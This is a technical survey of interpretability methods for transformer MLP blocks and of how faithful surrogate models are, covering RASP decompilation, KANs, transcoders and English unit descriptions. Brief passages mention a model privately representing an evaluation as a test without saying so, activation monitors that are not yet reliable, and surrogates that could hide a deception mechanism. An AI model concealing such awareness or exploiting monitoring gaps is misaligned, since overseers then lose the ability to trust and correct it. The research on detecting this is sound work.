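A special architecture isn't always necessary. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers of the ordinary GPT-2 design. They rewrote each whole network as a program in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, then deleted every line that made little difference. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the deletions cut the program from 16.2 million lines to three.

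An extraction counted as successful if the program made the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. The method worked on all eight algorithmic tasks where the network could handle longer inputs than it had seen in training, and failed on all six tasks where the network could not. It also worked on 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule).

All these networks had ordinary MLP blocks, so on small tasks the design of the block matters less than whether the network learned a general rule. However, not every block became a formula. In the sorting program, Huang and colleagues had to describe one step from its outputs for sample inputs. They also think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though parts of one might.

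### A learned curve on every connection

None of these networks was trained on ordinary text. Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, took a readable design to language. In an ordinary MLP block, each connection multiplies a number by a weight. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each connection applies its own learned curve, and each output is the sum of the results:

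y_j = f_j1(x_1) + f_j2(x_2) + … + f_jn(x_n)

In the version that Alves and Vicente studied most closely, a single connection computes

f(x) = w SiLU(x) + c_1 B_1(x) + … + c_5 B_5(x)

The functions B_1 to B_5, called B-splines, are fixed bumps that each cover part of the range of x. Training determines w and the five heights c.

Suppose x can range from −2 to 2 and its value is 2. SiLU(2) is 1.762, the first two bumps are zero, and the last three are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If w is 0.5 and the last three heights are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.6, the connection returns 0.881 + 0.05 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.631. Changing the last height, c_5, would alter the curve only for x above 0.

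The model has six layers and vectors of 384 entries, and one KAN layer replaces each MLP block. That makes 384 × 384 = 147,456 curves per block and 884,736 in total. Alves and Vicente reconstructed all of them and found that 87.8% were clearly nonlinear and only 0.4% were inactive. Each curve depends on a single number, so anyone can plot it and see exactly what the connection does. But this also means that one KAN layer can't multiply two inputs together, which a bilinear layer does in every neuron.

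### Why the curves looked simple

Alves and Vicente then took the 50 most active curves in each block and tried to match them with one of six simple functions, such as a straight line, a cubic or a sigmoid. At the coarsest setting, which divides the range of x into two intervals, 93.3% of the curves had a match with an R² above 0.99, usually a cubic. They repeated the experiment with finer divisions:

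| Intervals | Bumps per curve | Validation loss | Curves with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (retrained for this comparison) | 5 | 0.288 | 97% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.312 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 13 | 0.371 | 13.3% |
| 20 | 23 | 3.02 | 1% |

The good fit at the coarsest setting comes mostly from the B-spline bumps rather than from training. A sum of these bumps is a chain of cubic curves, one per interval, joined smoothly. With two intervals, only two cubics meet in the middle. Four of the six adjustable numbers can produce any cubic, and the other two can add only a change of shape at the join and some SiLU. A single cubic will therefore fit many such curves closely, whatever the network was trained on. In an untrained network with random heights, about 63% of the curves already had a match. Training made the curves simpler, but it raised the share with a match by only about 30 percentage points.

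Finer settings can also produce every cubic exactly, so if training favoured simple curves, they should have remained at those settings, but most of them disappeared. The extra wiggles may just be noise, since the coarsest network had the lowest loss without them.

Alves and Vicente call the first three losses comparable, which overstates how close the third is. It is 0.083 above the first, while the coarsest KAN and the best ordinary block in the same test differed by only 0.012. But going from two intervals to five raised the loss by just 0.024, while the share of matches fell by nearly 80 points.

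The same problem occurs outside language. In *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Bagrow and Bongard (2026) trained KANs with 13 bumps per curve on four scientific datasets, including one on the strength of concrete. Typically, only 3% to 26% of the active curves matched a single simple function at the same standard of fit.

### Comparison with ordinary blocks

To compare four designs, Alves and Vicente trained models of about 14 million parameters on ten million words of text, with ten random starting points for each design. They tested the models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

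| Block | Validation loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.0% |
| KAN with polynomial curves | 3.781 | 62.8% |
| KAN with rational curves (ratios of polynomials) | 3.800 | 63.1% |
| Ordinary block with GELU | 3.820 | 62.4% |

The accuracies range only from 62.4% to 63.1%, and on a supplementary set of sentences the ordinary block did best. Both KANs in the table keep the two weight matrices of an ordinary block and replace only its activation function with learned curves. Groups of neurons share these curves, so there isn't a separate one on every connection. Both KANs are about as hard to read as the block they replace, so the results don't show that a more readable block would perform equally well.

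The KAN with 884,736 separate curves did worse than the four designs in the table. Alves and Vicente trained it on the same text, and it scored about 59% on a smaller version of BLiMP, where all four scored about 63%. Its validation loss was about 0.25 higher, so its perplexity was about 28% higher. In an earlier test, it also took twice as long as an ordinary block to generate text.

Larger KANs also performed worse than conventional models. At 125 million parameters, a variant with a tiny neural network on each connection reached a perplexity of 20.96 on Wikipedia text, against 16.58 for an ordinary transformer. At 286 million, the rational version needed 5% more bits per byte of text than a SwiGLU model and ran at 57% of its speed. Doubling only the rational version's training closed most of the gap in bits per byte. These were single runs, so they are weak evidence about KANs in general.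 *A KAN-based Non-linear Factorization for Embedding Layer Compression* (2026) suggests that KANs are still rare in language processing because the inputs aren't smooth and training is unstable.

### The price of readability

Results from other designs suggest that the drawbacks depend on how much of the network has to be readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are zero, with as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. The parts of the network responsible for a simple task, such as closing a quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same loss. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), keeping such models readable beyond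 tens of millions of nonzero weights is still a challenge.

Making only a model's concepts readable seems to reduce performance much less than making its calculations readable as formulas. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling-8B, a model built around labelled concepts, though its internal calculations are not short formulas. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

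The KAN's individual curves are readable, but the block as a whole is not, because each output is a sum of 384 curves. Even if every curve were an exact cubic, one output would need 384 × 3 + 1 = 1,153 coefficients, and the whole block would need 442,752. An ordinary block of the same width has about 1.18 million weights, so the formula would still be more than a third as long. Alves and Vicente could remove the least active fifth to quarter of the connections with almost no loss, but that leaves more than 660,000 curves in the model. Removing neurons from an ordinary block worked about as well.

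Stacking layers also makes the full formula more complicated. If the first layer's curves are cubics, a cubic in the next layer acts on a sum of them, producing ninth powers and products of many different inputs. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, warn that a deep KAN written out in full can be as opaque as an ordinary network. Bagrow and Bongard note that the overall expression can be cumbersome even when each curve is simple.

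Two groups try to build short formulas during training instead of fitting them afterwards. Faroughi and colleagues train each unit to end up with one function from a list. Bagrow and Bongard let each connection combine several functions but penalise every one it uses. On data about concrete, their method cut the number of active curves from 448 to 61, while R² fell from 0.915 to 0.894. Both groups tested their methods on scientific data and equations, not on text.

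In the concrete data, the inputs to the first layer are quantities such as cement, water and age, so an engineer can learn something about concrete from a curve. In a language model, the inputs to the curves have no known meaning, and the equations for Qwen2.5-1.5B have the same problem.

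## Replacing blocks with sparse units and English descriptions

The main alternative to a short formula is a transcoder. This is a wider block that researchers train to imitate the original while only a few of its units are active on any token. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one unit, also called a feature or latent. A unit's row of W_enc holds its input weights, and its column of W_dec is the vector it adds to the residual stream. An ordinary MLP block has the same form, so the difference comes from the width and the training loss:

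‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_n)

The squared error rewards accurate imitation, and the other term penalises activity. The penalty removes weak activity but also shrinks the activity that remains. If a unit's output vector has length 1 and the best imitation would need an activation of 5, training minimises (5 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the activation is 4.5, and a unit that should have been at 0.3 switches off.

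*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) avoids the penalty with a TopK function, which keeps the k largest sums and sets the rest to zero. It also adds a matrix that acts directly on the input:

f(x) = W_2 TopK(W_1 x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2

The matrix handles the block's linear part, as Balogh's replacements for GPT-2 blocks did. The matrix improved the imitation without lowering the units' interpretability scores.

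### Why a larger block can be easier to read

The transcoders for Qwen3 in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 units per layer. A transcoder of that width for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose vectors have 1,536 entries, would have 503 million weights, 12 times as many as the block it replaced.

However, nearly all of those units are exactly zero on any one token. If 64 are active, the output is a constant vector plus 64 fixed vectors, each multiplied by its unit's activation. A researcher can study each unit separately by collecting the passages that activate it most and the tokens that its output vector makes more likely. The block's original neurons are harder to separate because SiLU is almost never exactly zero, so thousands of neurons contribute a little to every output.

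Connections between units are also simple. The residual stream adds up all outputs, so a unit with activation z_s and output vector d_s contributes

z_s (d_s · e_t)

to the sum entering a later unit with input weights e_t, apart from normalisation and any route through attention. If z_s is 3 and d_s · e_t is 0.4, the contribution is 1.2. Only z_s depends on the text. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the fixed factor is a property of the transcoder, and describes the original model only as far as the imitation is accurate.

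### How much behaviour replacement models keep

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built replacement models, in which transcoders stand in for every MLP block and attention works as before. The units of their cross-layer transcoders read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

For a small 18-layer model, their largest transcoder had 10 million units, of which 88 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text because they kept only those where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million units, 235 of them active on an average token, had a reconstruction error of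 21.7%.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports much higher agreement, with a replacement model for Qwen3-0.6B choosing the same token as the original 98.7% of the time. But the test used 50 prompts for each stage of one narrow kind of task, where many next tokens may be easy to predict. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy tokens.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues record the difference between each block's true output and the transcoder's, and add it back as a constant called an error term. If a block's true output is 5 and the units supply 4.2, the error term is 0.8. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation at their original values. The corrected model matches the original exactly, but it would do so even if the units supplied nothing, so the match is no evidence that the units explain the computation.

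The useful measure is how much of the computation still passes through error terms. On one sample prompt, units and input tokens supplied 80% of the inputs to the important steps, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the prompt. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figures were 78% and 37%. Gaps compound along a chain of steps. If error terms supply a fifth of the inputs at each of three steps, only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence can be traced back to the prompt.

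Cross-layer transcoders do better on this measure partly because they shorten the chains, but shorter chains can mislead. On a prompt about capitals, the separate transcoders had units for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced one another over several layers. The cross-layer version collapsed the repeated Copenhagen units into the first layer, so it would not show such reinforcement even if it occurred in the original model.

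Error terms sometimes hide nearly all of the model's computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in jumbled capitals, almost all the nodes on those tokens were error terms, so the team could not trace why the model refused.

### Units that copy the block's own neurons

Many transcoder units are copies of neurons already in the block. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, counting a unit as a copy if its input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3, copies accounted for 58% of all unit activity in the 1B model and 83% in the 27B model.

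A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, so it isn't obvious what its input direction would be. When the gate sum g is large and positive, the activation is approximately gu, which splits into two squares as a product in a bilinear layer does:

gu = ¼(u + g)² − ¼(u − g)²

where u is the up sum. A large positive activation requires a large u + g, and a large negative one requires a large g − u. Each neuron therefore acts like two units, one for each sign.

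Shabalin and Piotrowski also used the neurons directly, keeping only the few dozen most active on each token. On Gemma 3 4B, this alone imitated the block worse than a constant output would. After they trained a matrix to correct the output, the model's next-token probabilities were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although the transcoders still reproduced the block's output more accurately. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because they trained the matrix to match the probabilities as well as the block's output, while transcoders are usually trained on the output alone. Even so, the result shows that a surrogate can predict a block's output better but preserve the model's behaviour less well.

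The remaining units are less stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders of about a million units each from different random starting points, only 22,000 units in one had a close match in the other, and 10,500 of those were copies of neurons. It is doubtful that a unit found in only one run represents something in the original block. Undertraining may partly explain the instability, since many of the remaining units in a narrower transcoder had moved little from their random starting values.

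Transcoders do have an advantage for very specific concepts. For 75.6% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder unit responded most strongly to a passage containing the phrase, while this was true of almost no neurons.

### Predicting units from English descriptions

Researchers usually name a unit by looking at examples, which doesn't show whether the name is precise enough to say when the unit will be active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested this by running a model on the descriptions. Their organisation, EleutherAI, also presents the experiment under the title *Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*

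They trained a transcoder with 32,768 units, 32 of them active per token, on the MLP block in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M. They then replaced its input side as follows:

1. A language model reads passages where a unit is active and writes a one-sentence description.
2. Llama 3 8B reads the description and a new passage, and rates how strongly the last token should activate the unit.
3. A calibration step adjusts the ratings so that each unit is active about as often as it really is.
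4. The 32 highest predictions become the activations. The transcoder's original output vectors turn them into a block output, and Pythia predicts the next token.

With 10,000 passages, this took 327 million separate predictions. The intact model had a loss of 3.19 on these passages. Paulo and Belrose compared the modified versions with copies of Pythia saved earlier in its training:

| Sixth MLP block | Loss about equal to that of Pythia after |
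|---|---|
| Transcoder with its true activations | 25% of training |
| Transcoder with all activations predicted from English | 10–15% of training |
| Output set to zero | about the same as with English |

Replacing one of the 12 blocks with a transcoder therefore undid the benefit of most of the training data. Bushnaq (2024) had argued for this kind of comparison in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, because a small rise in loss can correspond to a large share of the training computation.

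The comparison with the zero baseline is stronger evidence against the descriptions. Using all 32,768 descriptions worked about as well as removing the block, so a predictor that ignored them and always answered "inactive" would have done almost as well. Replacing a random selection of units with predictions from their descriptions did more harm than setting the same share to zero.

Paulo and Belrose describe the baseline both as a zero vector in place of the block and as a transcoder with its units set to zero, which would keep W_skip and the constant. The rewritten block presumably kept them too. If the baseline was a true zero vector, the descriptions look even worse, because the rewritten block barely improved on it even with W_skip.

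They attribute this to false alarms. On an average token, 32 units should be active and 32,736 inactive. A predictor that correctly classified 99% of the inactive units would still activate 327 by mistake, about ten times the number that should be active. The actual figure was about 80%, which means roughly 6,500 false alarms. Even if the predictor found all 32 active units, they would make up only 0.5% of the units it marked as active.

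Calibration reduces the number of false positives but doesn't identify the right units. An average unit is active on one token in 1,024. If the predictor marks it as active on 200 of those 1,024 tokens, calibration keeps roughly the single highest rating and sets the others to zero, which often removes the one for the token where the unit was really active. Without calibration, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. When Paulo and Belrose calibrated with the units' true activity on the test passages, the rewritten model beat the zero baseline, but this calibration used information the descriptions don't contain.

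The experiment doesn't show how much of the error comes from the descriptions and how much from Llama 3 8B, the model that used them. That model is small by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the same descriptions. But it would still need to be right about inactive units 99.9% of the time to keep false alarms from outnumbering the truly active units.

### Formulas and sparse units compared

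Tan and colleagues' equations are far shorter than a transcoder:

| | Equations for a Qwen2.5-1.5B block | Transcoder with 163,840 units |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in total | about 65,000 | about 503 million |
| Variables | 32 mixtures of the input | the units |
| Meaning of the variables | unknown | often describable, but roughly |

At 20 words each, the descriptions for the Pythia block would add 655,000 words, more than the length of *War and Peace*. A reader needs only a few dozen of them for any one token, but the computer has to check every unit to identify them.

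Fidelity is harder to compare because the experiments used different models and texts. Replacing the layer 15 block with equations did about four-fifths as much damage as removing it. The Pythia transcoder also lost a lot of fidelity, but with its true activations it clearly did better than removal. A cross-layer transcoder replaces every block at once and still predicts the same token as the original model half the time on fairly hard prompts, whereas replacing ten of Qwen's 28 blocks with equations nearly tripled its perplexity.

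The units' names are the transcoder's main advantage, but they are less reliable than they look. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no unit active on all of them, though several had seemed to mean "say 'during'". Even in arithmetic, where they could check every case, they had thought a unit represented any sum ending in 5 when it actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

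### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and investigating why it misbehaved. The change is partly due to urgency, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

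Some newer work still uses small parts of a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen based on what activates them detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Other work translates whole vectors into English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a vector from the residual stream and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The training rewards descriptions that contain enough information to do this, whereas Paulo and Belrose wrote their descriptions first and tested them afterwards. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented its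 situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The method describes what a vector contains at one moment, but not how an MLP block computed it. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

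## Whether a surrogate behaves the same on new text and harder tasks

Tan and colleagues measured behaviour with their equations only by average perplexity on Wikipedia articles. This is a poor guide to whether the modified model still recalls dates, adds correctly and finishes long solutions, which its users would also want to know.

### What an average leaves out

The intact Qwen2.5-1.5B has an average loss of 2.379 per token. Suppose a surrogate changes nothing on 99% of tokens, but on the other 1% the probability of the correct token falls from 0.5 to 0.005. The loss on each of those tokens rises by ln 100 = 4.605, so the average rises by only 0.046 and perplexity goes from 10.79 to 11.30, even though the model now almost never gets those tokens right. If the surrogate also raised the probability of the correct token by 4.8% everywhere else, perplexity would not change.

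The equations for layer 15 raised perplexity by 0.44. This could mean every correct token became 4% less likely, or that 1% of them became 56 times less likely and the rest stayed the same.

Few tokens in a text state facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the example of a biography in which someone "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" at a university. Only the university's name is a fact about the person. They therefore measure what a model knows by adding up the loss on only the tokens that state a fact.

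*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) tested models compressed by several methods on financial tasks. Ranking the models by perplexity on Wikipedia text gave the right order for classification, but not for questions with numerical answers. One method, Wanda, preserved much more of the performance on classification than on numerical questions, where performance largely collapsed. In Alves and Vicente's comparison of block designs, validation loss was also an imperfect guide to grammar scores, though the differences were tiny.

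Perplexity tracks overall damage. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compressed nine small models to roughly two bits per weight and found a rank correlation of 0.96 between the rise in perplexity and the loss of the ability to define rare words. But that ability didn't disappear at any particular rise in perplexity. Perplexity rose by 18% in one of the models that held up well and by 45% in another.

Perplexity can be almost perfect even when the answer is wrong. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove this for copying a string of bits in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. If a transformer of a common type can confidently copy one string at any length, then at large enough lengths there is another string that it copies wrongly with nearly the same perplexity. For example, a model copying 999 zeros followed by a one might give each zero a probability of 0.999 and the final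 one a probability of 0.001. Its average loss is 0.008, for a perplexity of 1.008, but it gets the last bit wrong. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, showed the same trend on similar strings, though the results were very noisy.

Perplexity also depends on both accuracy and confidence. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident has an average loss of 0.47. A model that is right 85% of the time and always 85% confident has an average loss of 0.42, so the less accurate model has the lower perplexity.

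### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test of whether a simplified model that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on new ones. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the matching opening bracket, which it does in the second attention layer.

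Attention compares a vector for the current token with a vector for each earlier token. In one simplified version, Friedman and colleagues projected these vectors onto a few directions, using a close relative of PCA. In another, they replaced each vector with the nearest of a fixed set of cluster centres. In a third, they left the vectors unchanged but put all the attention on the single best match.

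With only four directions, the simplified model matched nearly all of the original's predictions on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. With eight directions, the simplified model did poorly at nesting depths of 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. The main directions seem to have captured coarse features, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and missed finer ones that mattered only in harder cases.

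The third version failed in the opposite way. It matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Anyone who studied it in place of the original would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting. Similarly, the physics formulas that did better than their networks on new data are less faithful models of those networks, even though they model the world better.

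Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on transformers that predict the next character of Java functions. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The largest gaps came when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head, which apparently copies earlier text, reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

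These were small models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified attention rather than MLP blocks. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, studied a similar problem in transcoders, which replace MLP blocks. They argue that on new kinds of text, the block's outputs vary along directions other than those the transcoder learned. Suppose the outputs vary along one direction on Wikipedia and along another, 30° away, on computer code. A surrogate whose outputs can only vary along the first direction captures cos² 30°, or 75%, of the squared size of the outputs on code. At 60° it captures 25%. The 8 output directions in Tan and colleagues' surrogates are also fixed.

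Lim and colleagues then adjusted the transcoders' output vectors using about 2,000 activations from the new text. On prompts designed to provoke false statements, using the transcoder in GPT-2 changed the loss by 0.047 before the adjustment and by 0.001 after it. In Pythia-1.4B, the change fell only from 0.035 to 0.028. The GPT-2 result suggests that most of the error there came from poorly placed output vectors. The same adjustment might also have helped on familiar text, but the main results include no figures for that, so they don't show how much of the error the new text caused.

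For safety work, the risk is that a surrogate lacks something the original model has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of researchers who find no mechanism for deception in a simplified model, though the original might still contain one.

### Language kept, mathematics lost

Some of the best evidence on harder tasks comes from attempts to make MLP blocks cheaper to run. Dong, Acun and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable LLM Reasoning Acceleration with Low-rank Distillation*, tested two methods that keep a block's weights but skip half of its neurons. One of them, GRIFFIN, keeps the neurons that were most active on the prompt. Dong and colleagues applied it only to the first half of each model's layers, and it still did great damage to mathematics:

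| Model and task | Original | With GRIFFIN | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions about a passage | 63.9 | 63.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, news summaries | 26.0 | 25.9 | 26.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 54.0 | 20.5 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | 79.4 | 42.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 2.5 | 6.7 |

The last two rows show results on harder, competition-style problems, for which the model writes long solutions. The other method, CATS, skips neurons whose gates are close to zero and usually lowered scores less. Larger models also lost less, except on the hardest problems. With GRIFFIN, a 14-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 92.8 to 89.8 on MATH-500, but from 63.3 to 32.5 on AIME.

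Dong and colleagues added a linear map of rank 256 to each block and trained it to supply what the skipped neurons would have contributed. They then trained all the maps together so that the model's final vectors matched the original's. The training used 20,000 synthetic mathematics examples, and the maps added about 1% to the number of weights. This distillation restored nearly all of Llama's score on school mathematics. For the 1.5B model, it recovered only about half of the loss on MATH-500 and less than a sixth of the loss on AIME.

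Long solutions are fragile because one wrong step can make the answer wrong. If a solution has 20 essential steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.99, it gets all 20 right 82% of the time. At 0.95 per step, this falls to 36%, although the average loss on those steps rises by only 0.04. The equations for layer 15 raise the average loss by the same amount.

Distribution shift can also happen within a single answer. The text moves away from the prompt as the model writes, so the neurons that GRIFFIN chose at the start may no longer be the right ones. With neurons chosen only at the start, the distilled 1.5B model scored 34.4 on another competition, AMC 2023. When Dong and colleagues chose the neurons again every 64 tokens, it scored 58.8, close to the original's 60.8.

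The contrast between language and mathematics is partly due to the set-up. Both methods process the prompt with the full model and skip neurons only while generating the answer. A question about a passage has a long prompt and a short answer, so the full model processes most of the text. Equations that replace a block would process the prompt as well, and might reduce performance on language tasks more than these two methods do.

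### How much a formula can store

Short formulas can also be expected to lose facts. A short formula can express a rule that produces many answers, but birthdays and capitals follow no rule, so a model has to store each one separately.

Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many such facts a model can store. They generated biographies of invented people with random birth dates, universities, employers and other details. These details amount to 47.6 bits of information per person, not counting the name. When every fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size and shape.

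At that rate, an MLP block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 41.3 million weights, could hold 82.6 million bits, or the details of about 1.7 million people. The surrogate's two projections have about 61,000 coefficients, which could hold 123,000 bits, enough for about 2,600 people. Even if all 32 bits of every coefficient were used to store facts, the total would be 2 million bits, or 2.4% of the block's capacity.

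The real figure must be far lower, because PCA chooses the projections to capture variance, not to store facts. The eight formulas, which PySR fits, are the only part fitted to how the outputs depend on the inputs. Their constants, at most 120 or so, can hold fewer than 4,000 bits, enough for facts about roughly 80 people.

Other estimates of the storage rate include about 3.6 bits per parameter for random data (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025, *How much do language models memorize?*) and about 0.8 in another setting (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026). The choice of rate hardly matters here, because the block holds about 670 times as much as the projections if both store at the same rate. A small set of numbers can still store a fair amount if trained to. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) added 38,400 trainable numbers to the MLP blocks of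 a small frozen model, and these stored about 121,000 bits.

The weakest assumption is that a real block is close to its storage capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that the storage rate halved when each fact appeared only 100 times, and fell by a further factor of 20 when seven eighths of the training text was junk. At the resulting rate of 0.05 bits per parameter, the block would hold 2.1 million bits, still 17 times the surrogate's 123,000.

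The argument also depends on the facts being stored in the MLP blocks. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without MLP blocks could store nearly 2 bits per parameter after enough training, so attention can store facts too. When equations replace one block, the other 27 MLP blocks may still store some of the same facts.

The argument also does not rule out short formulas for narrow functions. A table of all 3,481 sums modulo 59 would take about 20,500 bits, but the rule that generates them fits on one line. A formula might therefore capture what a block does for arithmetic or grammar but lose nearly all the facts the block stores about people and places.

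### Tests for a symbolic surrogate

Six kinds of test would show much more than perplexity on Wikipedia. None of them appears in Tan and colleagues' results for their equations, but there are related results for other replacements:

| Test | What to measure | Related result |
|---|---|---|
| Other text | Loss on fiction, dialogue and code, against removing the block | Balogh's fine-tuned matrices improved on Wikipedia but got worse on novels |
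| Factual recall | Loss on the tokens that state a fact, for common and rare facts | Heavily compressed models lost definitions of rare words |
| Arithmetic | Share of exact answers | Skipping neurons cut Llama's GSM8K score from 54.0 to 20.5 |
| Long generation | Final answers after thousands of tokens | Skipping neurons cut a small model's AIME score from 30.0 to 2.5 |
| Agreement with the original | Share of tokens with the same top choice, and the size of the worst differences | Anthropic's transcoders matched the top choice on 50% of fairly hard prompts |
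| Interventions | Whether a change to the block's input has the same effect on its output | McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS usually had the predicted effect |

Tan and colleagues studied arithmetic, but in an unmodified Llama model. Their speed tests timed passes over existing text, so they don't show how the equations behave when the model generates new text.

Agreement has to be measured token by token, because two models can have the same perplexity and always predict different tokens. Suppose two tokens are each correct half the time. If one model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other gives them 0.4 and 0.6, their average losses are identical but their top choices always differ.

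Interventions are the hardest test for equations that depend on PCA. Tan and colleagues' equations use only 32 of the 1,536 directions in a block's input. If a researcher changes the input only along the other 1,504, the equations return the same output, however much the original block's output changes.
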